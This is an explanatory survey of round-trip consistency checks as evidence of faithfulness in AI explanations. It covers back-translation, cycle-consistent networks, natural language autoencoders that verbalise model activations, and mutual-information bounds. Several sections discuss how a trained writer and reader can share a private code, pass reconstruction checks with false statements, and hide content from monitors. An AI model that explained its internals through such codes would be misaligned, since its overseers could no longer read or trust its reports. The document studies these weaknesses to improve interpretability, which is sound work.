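# Round-trip consistency as a test of faithfulness in AI explanations

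## What a round-trip check is and what faithfulness means

A round-trip check scores an explanation by how well someone can recover the thing explained from it. The idea comes from translation. A person who knows no Russian can test a Russian translation of an English sentence by having it translated back into English and comparing the two English versions. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tried this on free online translation systems. "The spirit is willing but the flesh is weak" went into Russian and came back as "The spirit wishes, but the flesh is weak". The sentence kept its meaning despite a small change in wording, and the Russian translation was reasonable.

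A round-trip check can pass a bad translation or fail a good one. One translation system turned "tit for tat" into a meaningless Portuguese phrase, then translated that phrase back into English as "tit for tat". The same system produced an acceptable Italian version of "Select this link to look at our home page", but translated it back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

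Researchers now apply the same test to language models, the AI systems that read and produce text. These models can summarise a document or give reasons for their answers, and with extra training they can describe their own internal states. These explanations are often hard to verify, and for internal states nobody has a correct description to compare them with. It is much easier to check whether the original can be reconstructed from the explanation, and a computer can do this millions of times.

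Every version of the check has the same parts. Call the thing explained the source, x. A writer turns x into an explanation, z, and a reader turns z into x′, an attempt at the source. A score s then measures how close the attempt came:

x → z → x′, with score s(x, x′)

The explanation z affects the score only through what the reader does with it, so a false sentence raises the score as much as an equally helpful true one. The result also depends on the choice of s. If s counts shared words, "The spirit wishes" would lose points, but if s measures similarity of meaning, it might not.

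### What the reader recovers

In the simplest case, the reader recovers a text. *CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) uses the check to choose among answers from small language models. A model writes five worked solutions to a question. If no answer has a majority, a second model reads each solution and generates the question it seems to answer. Each generated question is then scored on its similarity to the original. The score combines BLEU, which counts short runs of words that two texts share (weight 0.4), with the similarity between lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each sentence (weight 0.6). The method selects the solution whose question scores highest. Kim and Yoon expect a correct solution to lead back to the original question, and a solution based on a misreading to lead to a different one.

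The source can also be a model's behaviour, meaning its outputs on particular inputs. Here the writer is often the model itself, explaining an answer. The reader, a person or another model, uses the explanation to predict an output, and the score measures how well the prediction matches the model's actual output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an early version called forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation, but not the model, and try to work out the model's decision. An explanation's simulatability is how well people can do this. Readers in such a test see the input as well as z, and the input alone may reveal the answer.

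A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers for every position in the text. Each of these lists is called an activation. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that responds to a recognisable kind of input, such as mentions of Texas. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains the usual hypothesis that a model holds more features than an activation has numbers, so the features overlap and each number helps represent many of them. To find out one thing about an activation, such as whether the text is in French, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads that property directly from the numbers.

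An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a restricted internal code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from that code. A sparse autoencoder restricts the code by letting only a few of its many units be active at once. Researchers who train one on activations find features that they can often name. They may find millions, too many to interpret by hand according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, so they have a language model write the labels. A second model then reads a label and predicts where in a text the feature will respond. The label's score measures how well those predictions match the feature's actual activity.

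In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a passage of English as the autoencoder's code. One model, the verbalizer, writes the passage from an activation, which is a list of numbers. A second model, the reconstructor, produces an activation from the passage. The score depends on the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations.

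### From back-translation to cycle consistency

Translators used round-trip checks, called back-translation, long before anyone tried them on neural networks. *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013) describes the basic procedure. One bilingual person translates a text, and another who has not seen the original translates it back. If the result matches the original, that suggests the first translation is sound. *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) did the most to establish the method in social science. Brislin had ninety-four bilinguals from the University of Guam, representing ten languages, translate or back-translate six essays, and tried five ways of judging whether a translation was equivalent to its original.

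Brislin meant "suggests" and no more. As Coulthard recounts, he gave three reasons why a match might mislead:

- Translators may share a convention, such as always exchanging "amigo" and "friend", which restores the original word even where the two are not equivalent.
- A good back-translator may make sense of a poor translation.
- The first translator may carry the grammar of the source language over intact, which makes the return trip easy and leaves a text that is useless for questioning people who speak only the target language.

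The same worries have returned now that machines are both writer and reader. The two may share a private code, or the reader may guess from background knowledge. Health researchers still use the original method of translating a text into another language and back. *Questionnaires on Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* describes a translation into French in which the team judged 195 of 201 expressions equivalent to the originals after back-translation.

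Computer vision researchers turned the test into a way of teaching networks. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, wanted a network G that turns a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. They had no matching pairs to learn from, only a pile of each. One part of their method is a network that tries to tell G's output from real zebra photographs, while G learns to fool it. This pushes the output towards looking like zebras, but it leaves G free to answer any horse with any zebra. So they also trained a network F to turn zebras into horses, and added a penalty that they called the cycle consistency loss:

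average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

Here x runs over the horse photographs and y over the zebra photographs, and the bars stand for the sum of the pixel-by-pixel differences. The penalty is small only if photographs come back nearly unchanged after being translated both ways, so the zebra picture has to retain enough information about the original horse photograph for F to restore it. Zhu and colleagues explained the principle with a sentence translated from English to French and back. They also noted that their two networks amount to a pair of autoencoders, each using a picture of the other animal as its code.

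A good score means something different once the round trip becomes a training signal. In back-translation, the client compares the versions after the first translator has finished, so a match is evidence about a translation that nobody tuned to produce a match. In training, the score is used to adjust the writer, which drifts towards whatever raises the score, whether or not it is sound. Zhu and colleagues used the zebra-spotting network to judge the middle picture separately. Natural language autoencoders have weaker constraints on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in their objective makes the text readable, or even related in meaning to the activation; they rely on initial training on summaries and on a penalty for straying from it. Kim and Yoon's method falls between test and training. The small model never learns from the score, but choosing the best of five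 solutions still selects for whatever raises the score.

### Faithfulness and the properties near it

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. A summary describes a document rather than a reasoning process, so it is faithful if its statements are true of the document. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation only approximates the process it describes, so it leaves things out and will be wrong for some inputs. They would rather assess how faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input.

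Several other properties are easy to mistake for faithfulness, and an invented example shows the difference. Suppose a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative has learned to call any review with an exclamation mark positive and to judge the rest by their words. It reads "The plot drags, but the lead actor is superb!" and answers "positive". The table shows how three possible explanations of this answer fare with a reader who sees the explanation but not the review.

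| Explanation | Convincing to people | Supported by the review | Enough to recover the answer | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The reviewer praises the lead actor." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The reviewer praises the music." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "The punctuation settled it." | Hardly | No | No | Yes |

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, will mistake the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the more plausible explanations accompany the correct answers, but every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on. They advise against using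 human judgement to evaluate faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

A statement has source support if it appears in, or follows from, the text the model was reading. A specific statement without source support is a confabulation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public summary of the work on verbalizers, shows a description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that does not contain it. Anyone can catch such an error by checking the text. But a statement may lack source support and still be right about the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations presented the user as really a Russian speaker, which the prompt did not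 establish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. This is some evidence that the model did represent the user as a Russian speaker.

An explanation is sufficient if it contains enough information for the reader to recover the source, even if the explanation is false. For example, an explanation that cites a review's praise for the music can be sufficient even if the review never mentions music.

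A model is self-consistent when its outputs agree with one another. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) examined tests designed to measure faithfulness and concluded that they measure self-consistency instead. One such test gives the model the reasons from its explanation as a new input and checks whether its answer stays the same. The film-review model would pass this test. Given "The lead actor is superb", with no exclamation mark, it would use the words and answer "positive" again, although the words played no part in its first answer.

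Parcalabescu and Frank hold that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because an answer and its explanation may agree even when different inner workings produced them. When they ran existing tests on the same eleven open models and five tasks, the results differed widely, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same property. For some of these tests, passing doesn't even seem necessary for faithfulness. The film-review model's one true explanation, "The punctuation settled it", contains no exclamation mark, so the model may not reach its original answer when given that explanation as input.

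In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) use "consistency" more broadly, to mean any required relation among a model's responses to related inputs, and they treat faithful self-description as a special case. Their definition can include a model's predictions of what will happen when a researcher alters its activations, and consistency of that kind does involve the model's internals. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection still applies to tests that compare only the texts a model produces.

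An explanation can let readers predict a model's behaviour on some inputs while misdescribing its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg trace checks based on prediction to an assumption, whose merits they leave open, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that held, an explanation that let readers predict a model perfectly would have to describe its reasoning correctly. But suppose one model classifies reviews by their words, and another labels a review positive whenever it contains an exclamation mark. Both will label a rave that ends in an exclamation mark positive, but they will disagree about a scathing review that ends "Never again!"

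The corresponding check for internal states is an intervention, in which a researcher changes the state and observes whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld describe a case from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5, another Anthropic model. A question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas activated a "Texas" feature before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

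## What a successful round trip proves

Anyone who takes a good round-trip score as evidence of faithfulness is relying on an argument like this one:

1. The reader recovered the source from the explanation.
2. So the explanation carries information about the source.
3. So the explanation's statements, read in their ordinary sense, carry that information.
4. So those statements are true.

Each of these conclusions needs a further assumption to follow from the line before it. To see what is missing, suppose the source is Paris, Rome, Oslo or Cairo, each equally likely. A writer sees the city and writes a few words. A reader sees the words and names a city.

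### From recovery to information

One correct answer proves little, because a reader who never saw the explanation would still be right a quarter of the time by guessing. The evidence comes from comparing the reader's accuracy over many sources with that rate.

Information theory makes this comparison exact. The entropy H(X) is the average uncertainty about the source before anyone reads the explanation, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information between source and explanation:

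I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

For the four cities, H(X) is 2 bits, enough to answer two yes-or-no questions. An explanation that always identifies the city carries both bits.

With real explanations, nobody can calculate H(X|Z) directly, because that would require the true probability of every source given every possible text. Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm* (2003), showed that the performance of any reader at all sets a lower limit on the mutual information. Let q(x|z) be the probability that the reader gives to source x after reading explanation z. Then

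I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x|z)]

where E is the average over sources and their explanations. The proof rests on the fact that no reader can do better on average than one who knows the true probabilities p(x|z). That ideal reader's average log-probability is exactly −H(X|Z), which makes the two sides equal. Every other reader falls short, so its score understates the information.

If a reader always gives the right city a probability of 1, the average log-probability is 0 and the lower limit is the full 2 bits. If the reader ignores the explanation and gives each city a probability of 1/4, the average is −2 and the limit is 0. A good score therefore establishes that the explanation contains the information, but a bad score may only mean that the reader failed to use it. The limit can also fall below zero, as it did for a few poor decoders when Barber and Agakov simulated a base station separating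 the signals of several mobile phones.

Natural language autoencoders use squared distance instead of log-probability, but reducing the squared error also raises the limit if the reader's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around its reconstruction. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, uses this equivalence and concludes that reconstruction training "promotes faithful concept extraction", since the concepts must retain enough information to rebuild what an agent observed. This is sufficiency, and the derivation doesn't address whether a description of such a concept would be true.

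The inference from recovery to information also fails if the reader knows something about the source from elsewhere. A reader with a photograph of the city can name it whatever the writer says. If S stands for this extra evidence, the explanation's contribution is what it adds for someone who already has S:

I(X;Z|S) = H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S)

This is zero whenever S alone settles the matter. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a result of this kind about descriptions of activations. If the transcript of a conversation settles a fact, the description adds no information about it. A reader with limited computing power might still find the fact easier to extract from the description.

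Background knowledge causes a similar problem. Suppose Paris now comes up 97% of the time and each of the other cities 1%. A reader who always answers "Paris" will be right 97% of the time without reading the explanation. The entropy of the source has fallen to 0.24 bits, so even perfect accuracy would show only that the explanation carries 0.24 bits.

Researchers can measure what the reader gets from elsewhere by giving it explanations that belong to other sources. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, takes the average similarity between reconstructions and mismatched activations as a floor, and rescales the score:

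(similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

A score of 0 means the result is no better than that of a mismatched pair, and 1 means perfect recovery. Denamganaï uses the same kind of rescaling to score how well a monitor can pick a true account from among false ones, with the floor set by shuffled evidence.

An explanation that gets only the topic right will beat a randomly mismatched one. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses more similar mismatches. For the sentence "Alice lent Bob a book", the mismatched explanation comes from "Bob lent Alice a book". A separate model then answers who lent the book, once from each explanation, and the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities it gives to the correct answer. An explanation that reports only that a book was lent scores zero.

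### From information to ordinary meaning

Suppose the writer always names the next city on the list: "Rome" for Paris, "Oslo" for Rome, "Cairo" for Oslo and "Paris" for Cairo. Every statement is false. A reader trained alongside this writer learns to step back one place and recovers the city every time, so the explanations carry the full 2 bits. If the reader were given explanations drawn at random, its accuracy would drop to 25%, which would confirm that it uses the writer's words but wouldn't reveal that they are false.

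Mutual information depends only on how reliably each text accompanies each source, and the meaning of the text doesn't enter into it. If σ is any rule that swaps texts one for one, then

I(X;σ(Z)) = I(X;Z)

There are 24 ways to assign the four names to the four cities. All 24 give perfect recovery if the reader uses the same assignment, but only one is correct for all four cities, and nine are wrong for all four.

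Denamganaï proves the same for any writer and reader. Let the rule σ change the writer's texts, and let the reader undo the change before it starts:

(reader ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ writer) = reader ∘ writer

The sign ∘ means "applied after". The two changes cancel, so any score that depends only on the pair's input and output stays the same. But a person who reads the changed text at face value will find different claims in it, so no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee what that person will learn. Denamganaï connects this with the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which a sender and a receiver succeed together and a signal means only what the two have settled on.

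The proof compares relabelled versions of a single pair. Denamganaï points out that it doesn't rule out a link among the pairs that training actually produces, where those that reconstruct better may also be easier to understand. But the danger is real in networks that translate images, at least where nothing anchors the middle step. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (2020) describes a test of cycle consistency on images of digits, in which each digit should have stayed the same digit. The trained networks tended to permute the digits instead, for example by turning 2 into 6 and 6 into 2. *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026) constructs a similar case for networks that encode movement, where reordering the code's numbers and flipping their signs changes none of the losses.

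Such networks often do find the mapping that people want. Galanti, Benaim and Wolf (2018) argue in *Generalization Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with WGANs* that training succeeds when it settles on the least complex mapping that fits, and that this tends to be the intended one. A similar preference for simplicity may favour ordinary English in natural language autoencoders. Both models start from a language model that already uses words in their usual senses, so they would have to learn a private code in addition. Dingeto found that some pairs do learn one.

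Replacing the trained partner with an outside reader exposes the city code. A reader who takes the words at face value answers "Rome" when the writer says "Rome", and is wrong every time, which is worse than guessing. If this reader gives 97% to the named city and 1% to each of the others, the lower limit on the information is 2 + log₂ 0.01, or about −4.6 bits. The explanations still carry 2 bits, but the reader wrongly assumes that the words carry them in their ordinary sense.

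### From ordinary meaning to truth

An outside reader who succeeds gives better evidence, but still not proof that the statements are true. Suppose the writer names the right city but adds a false clause, as in "Paris, which stands on the Danube", and adds the same false clause for Rome, Oslo and Cairo. A sensible reader goes by the name and ignores the river, so it recovers every city and the writer is not penalized for the false clause. Šekrst and Geld describe such a clause as "riding free" on the part of the explanation that identifies the city. Dingeto traces the problem to the objective, which gives the same score to claims that lead to the same reconstruction.

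A false statement can also help a reader identify the source even when the reader takes it in its ordinary sense. If the writer describes Oslo as "a Swedish city", a reader who knows the four possibilities will choose Oslo, because it is the closest to Sweden. The film-review explanation that cited praise for the music worked in the same way.

### True explanations that fail

Now take a writer that says only whether the city is European. It is always right. "Not European" identifies Cairo, but "European" leaves three cities, and the reader can only pick one of them. It recovers the source half the time:

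¾ × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = ½

The explanations carry 2 − ¾ log₂ 3 bits, or about 0.81. On both measures, this truthful writer does worse than the one that always names the wrong city. The table compares the writers, using what each would say about Paris.

| Explanation | True | Information | Recovered by a trained partner | Recovered by a face-value reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Yes | 2 bits | 100% | 100% |
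| "Rome" | No | 2 bits | 100% | 0% |
| "Paris, which stands on the Danube" | In part | 2 bits | 100% | 100% |
| "A European city" | Yes | 0.81 bits | 50% | 50% |
| "A capital city" | Yes | 0 bits | 25% | 25% |

The last writer shows why truth alone would be a poor target. All four cities are capitals, so "a capital city" is true of each but doesn't help tell them apart. Denamganaï notes that "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, and that a writer rewarded for truth alone could win by saying nothing informative. The proposed remedy is to measure how informative a statement is by the negative logarithm of the share of sources it is true of. "A capital city" scores 0 bits, "a European city" 0.42 and "Cairo" 2. A good explanation would be the most informative one that is still true. Round-trip checks are good at detecting vague statements like "a capital city", but they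 reward informative statements without requiring them to be true.

Some true and informative statements earn nothing at all, because of the way the score works. Lek and colleagues give an example with activations. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and always has length 1. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, which is worth 1 bit. But the reader has to commit to a single arrow, also of length 1, and the score is its squared distance from the true one. The best expected score is

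2 − 2 × (length of the average of the remaining possibilities)

Left and right cancel out, so their average has length 0 and the expected error is 2. The error is the same without the explanation, because all four directions cancel out too, so saying "horizontal" doesn't reduce it. The word would help a reader who also had a blurred copy of the activation. If that copy left "up" and "right" about equally likely, "horizontal" would rule out "up". Lek and colleagues built a training method on that idea.

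A pass is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for faithfulness. The claim that it isn't necessary assumes that a faithful explanation can leave things out. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for models that drive cars. Such a model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then plots a path. Its reasoning is faithful only if each stage passes on everything relevant to the next, and the path depends on the scene only through these stages. Foutter and colleagues prove that such reasoning will always pass a perfect check of whether the stages agree with one another, so under their definition passing is necessary. By that standard, "a European city" would be unfaithful if the next stage needed to know which city. Passing is still not sufficient, because a model might write perfectly consistent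 reasoning but compute the path some other way.

### What would make a pass stronger evidence

Comparisons with mismatched explanations help to show that an explanation contains information. The choice of reader matters most for showing that the information is in the text's ordinary meaning rather than in a code. A reader trained together with the writer can learn the writer's code. Fixing the reader in advance prevents this, but a writer trained against a fixed reader may still discover its quirks, so the best reader is one that had no part in the training.

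Treviso and Martins (2020) saw this difficulty in a simpler setting in *The Explanation Game*. An explainer picks a few words from a text, and a "layperson", usually a small model, uses them to predict how a classifier labelled the text. When the two train together, they might agree on a trivial signal. For example, an explainer given the label could pick "the" for positive reviews and "of" for negative ones. Treviso and Martins therefore banned such common words and hid the classifier's label from the explainer most of the time, so that it received the label in only 20% of cases by the end of training. They also kept the layperson simple, because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations. They treated success as a measure of an explanation's plausibility, not as proof of its faithfulness, and added a separate training term that pushes the explainer to take account of the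 classifier's internal state.

The best argument for round-trip checks is that a limit on length should discourage false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reason that claims that don't reflect the activation should in theory contribute little to its reconstruction. Their descriptions have to fit into fewer than 500 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes, so a false statement takes up room that a useful one could fill, and training should remove it.

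Zhang and Turner tested part of this argument in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026). They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in a writer's initial training data, and the writer repeated it in all its explanations. Training for reconstruction, with a limit of 150 tokens, removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps, or 12% of the run. In a second version, the descriptions expressed a love of Carthage through metaphors that were harder to separate from the rest of the text. Carthage still appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 steps and in 0.6% after 200 steps.

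The limit worked because the sentence about Carthage was the same for every activation, which made it useless for reconstruction. It won't necessarily remove false statements that vary with the source, since these can help reconstruction. "Rome" takes up no more room than "Paris", and "a Swedish city" is useful if it points to Oslo. When Zhang and Turner started a writer on deliberately false descriptions, its claims remained almost entirely implausible, yet it reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a normal writer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had thought that further training might reduce confabulation, since deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

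## Regenerating the source from translations, summaries, code and solutions

A bilingual reader can check a translation against its source, and anyone can check a summary against its document, but nobody can check a description of an activation this directly. Tasks that turn one text into another are therefore the best for testing whether round-trip scores agree with independent judgements of the intermediate text. How well they agree depends partly on how much of the source that text should preserve. A translation should keep the whole meaning, a summary should drop most of the detail, and the solution to a maths problem need not preserve the question at all.

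### Translation

Experts on machine translation distrusted round trips long before anyone tested them. Somers knew of no published experiment, so he ran two. In the first, he checked whether round trips could show which of five free online systems was best. He took four texts of about 100 sentences each, from French tourist offices and the European Parliament, and translated each one out and back with every system. For each of the 20 combinations of text and system, he scored the forward translation against a human translation and the returned text against the original.

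With BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, the two scores had a correlation of −0.04, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly and 0 would mean they had no straight-line relation. With a second measure of word overlap, the correlation was 0.61, which Somers still thought was far from useful. For two of the texts, the system with the best forward translation ranked fourth or fifth on the return trip.

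In the second experiment, Somers compared three hard texts with three easy ones: the story of Goldilocks, some Canadian weather bulletins and a set of tourist phrases. The easy texts had better forward translations, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six.

Somers blamed word-for-word translation. When a system couldn't analyse a sentence, it translated each word separately, and translating back restored much the same words. A sentence about a Russian court case came back beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us that the courts it released have". It still scored 0.59 on BLEU because it contained about two-thirds of the original words. Somers conceded that human ratings of the returned texts might have given different results.

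Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, narrowed the explanation to the copying of unknown words, which the statistical systems of the 2000s often left untranslated. Leaving "Biotech" in English in a German sentence makes the translation worse, but ensures that the word is still there after translation back into English. Zhuo and colleagues trained statistical systems for six translation directions, once with copying and once with unknown words dropped. With copying, the correlation between forward and round-trip scores was between −0.90 and −1.00, so worse forward translations went with better round-trip scores. Without copying, the correlation was 0.99 or higher in every direction.

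The rank correlations, which compare only the order of the systems, were less impressive, ranging from 0.20 to 1.00 without copying. From German to English, the rank correlation was 0.20 although the ordinary correlation was 1.00. This probably means that one or two very different systems produced the high ordinary correlation, and that round trips were little help in ranking the rest.

Neural translation systems copy about half as many words as the statistical systems they replaced, and most of the words they copy are names that should stay the same. Zhuo and colleagues used one neural system's results to fit a formula that predicts forward scores from round-trip scores. Its predictions also had correlations of 0.80 or more with the actual scores for other systems and for languages not used in the fitting.

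They then tried to rank five systems on news articles in ten translation directions, and the results depended heavily on the starting language. One can assess English-to-Chinese translation by translating a Chinese text into English and back. Round trips like this, which start in the target language, gave an average correlation of 0.86, probably because the direction being assessed comes last and its output is compared directly with the original text. People who have a text to translate and can't read the result start in the source language instead. Those round trips gave an average correlation of 0.58, and only 0.19 for English to Chinese.

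Round trips were also much worse at judging single sentences than at ranking translation systems. Their correlation with human ratings of single sentences was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.44 for English to German. A model that read the source and the translation side by side reached 0.47 and 0.64, and adding the round-trip scores raised these only to 0.48 and 0.67. This weakness matters for explanations because people usually read them one at a time. *Revisiting Round-trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) had reported better results by comparing meaning instead of wording. Its scores agreed with human judgements more closely than any entry in a 2019 competition on estimating translation quality, and the choice of system used to translate back made little difference.

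Zhuo and colleagues defended against copying by having every system in a competition translate every other system's output back. They tested this on groups of three to five ordinary systems, plus two statistical systems that copied words. When each system translated back only its own output, the check never identified the two copiers, and the correlation between estimated and true quality fell to between −0.30 and −0.40. When the systems translated back one another's output, the check identified both copiers every time and the correlation rose to at least 0.92. Much of that rise came from separating very bad systems from decent ones. Without copiers, the method helped in groups of three or four systems and slightly hurt in groups of five.

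Language models have since revived interest in round trips. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue that round trips test language ability better than translated maths problems do. In their benchmark, a model translates 200 English passages through eight chains of four languages each and back into English. Another language model compares the two English versions and deducts 1, 5 or 25 points for each error, depending on severity. A passage needs 80 points to pass. The best model passed 97% of the time on chains of widely used languages, but only 59% of the time on chains that included languages such as Hausa and Quechua, where no other model passed more than 32% of the time.

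To check these scores against human opinion, Skorobogat and colleagues compared results from simpler round trips, through one foreign language, with ratings from LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.94, compared with −0.09 for a translated maths benchmark. But the comparison covered only three models, each with and without extended reasoning. With six items, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. The users were also rating answers in general, not translations.

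Skorobogat and colleagues also responded to the old objections. They wrote 60 sentences full of idioms, ambiguous words and awkward grammar, and found that models ranked in much the same order on these as on the main benchmark. When an intermediate translation was clumsy, the stronger models often kept the clumsiness when translating back, because they were told to translate faithfully. That is a good reason to think modern systems hide fewer errors. The matching rankings are weaker evidence because both come from round trips, and they would still agree if round trips failed to reveal the same errors in both sets of sentences.

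### Edits that can be undone

Some editing tasks should lose nothing. An assistant might split an accounting ledger into one file for each type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, this restores the original ledger. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) built a benchmark from pairs of instructions like these, covering 52 kinds of professional document, including subtitles, crystal structures and recipes. Each model made ten consecutive round trips on the same document, 20 edits in all, and started a new session for each edit.

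The final comparison depends on the kind of document. For recipes, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares each part. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. This avoids the weakness that Somers found in BLEU, which gave a high score to a nonsensical sentence because it contained the right words.

All 19 models damaged the documents. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, lost 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all models was about 50%. Python files were the exception, and 17 of the 19 models returned them essentially intact. The loss after one round trip poorly predicted later losses. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% of the content after the first trip, but after ten, GPT 5 had preserved 48% and Kimi K2.5 64%.

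A round trip suits this purpose better than it suits translation. When a translation comes back garbled, the error may lie in the return leg, which was added only for the test. Here the user would delegate both edits, so damage in either direction counts against the model. A model could still get a perfect score by ignoring the instruction to split the ledger and returning it unchanged. Laban and colleagues checked that the models actually attempted the edits. They also excluded edits that only add material, because a model could undo these by cutting off the end of the document.

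The benchmark is good at detecting lost and altered content, but it can miss an error that the reverse edit cancels, so even a perfect score would not establish the quality of the middle document. For example, if a model files a plane ticket under "office supplies" when it splits the ledger, merging the files by date puts the ticket back in its proper place and removes the mistake.

### Data and programs put into words

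Data-to-text systems turn records, such as a person's birthplace and education, into sentences. The wording can vary, but the sentences should keep every fact. In cycle training, one model turns data into text, another turns text into data, and each learns to reverse the other's conversion. *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) reports that this works well when there are few matched examples of data and text. Human annotators counted factual errors, invented additions and missing information. Cycle training produced fewer of each, even compared with a model trained on a full set of matched examples.

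This is better evidence than a high reconstruction score, because the annotators compared the sentences directly with the data. They also found that all three models invented information more often than they got facts wrong. Invented information is harder for a cycle to remove than factual errors, because the partner can ignore it and still recover the record, as with the false clause about the Danube. But the two models trained without cycles had the same tendency, so the cycle didn't cause it.

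Computer programs can be compared by their behaviour instead of their wording. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) had a model describe a piece of code in English and write new code from the description, then ran the original program's tests on the new code. Two programs can behave the same way but look completely different, and running tests detects this where BLEU would not. The scores correlated strongly with the models' results on existing programming benchmarks, and the method needs no human-written descriptions. Laban and colleagues name it as a forerunner of their own method.

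Running tests makes the last step of the check much more reliable, but the description can still be wrong. Take a function that returns the largest number in a list. The description "returns the highest price in a list of prices" is false because the code has nothing to do with prices, but any competent programmer who reads it will write a function that passes the tests. A description that simply quoted the code would also pass. If the reader can see the surrounding program, the reader may guess what the function does from the places that use it. A fair test would therefore compare this reader's success with that of a reader who sees the surrounding program but no description.

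### An explainer for verification certificates

*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) makes a more ambitious claim for round trips, that an explanation of a certificate is faithful if and only if the certificate can be rebuilt from it. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove that a system obeys a rule or to find a case where it doesn't. It produces a certificate that a computer can check but an auditor may find unreadable. In a bank's compliance system, for example, a certificate might list the steps by which a transaction can get from an identity check to settlement. Rodriguez and colleagues trained one small network to write an English explanation of a certificate and another to rebuild the certificate from the explanation.

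A program then compares the two certificates fact by fact. Let F(C) be the set of facts in the original certificate and F(C′) the set in the rebuilt one. The sign ∩ picks out the facts they share, and the bars count them:

soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|

Soundness is the share of rebuilt facts that were in the original, and completeness is the share of original facts that were rebuilt. In an example from Rodriguez and colleagues, a certificate with eight facts is rebuilt with seven, all correct, so its soundness is 1 and its completeness is 0.875. They want perfect soundness but let completeness vary, because an auditor may not need every step of a long path.

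Separating the two measures improves on a single score because it distinguishes omissions from errors. But both formulas compare one certificate with another and do not include the explanation itself, so they measure the explanation's truth only if the second network parses it correctly and turns every claim in it into facts.

Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless write that the cycle "enforces soundness by construction". They argue that if the first network invents a step, the second will include that step in the rebuilt certificate and the comparison will expose it. This would be true if the second network interpreted every word literally. But the two networks train together, so the second could learn to correct a consistent error, as the partner did in the example of the four cities. It may also skip a false remark that doesn't correspond to any fact in a certificate.

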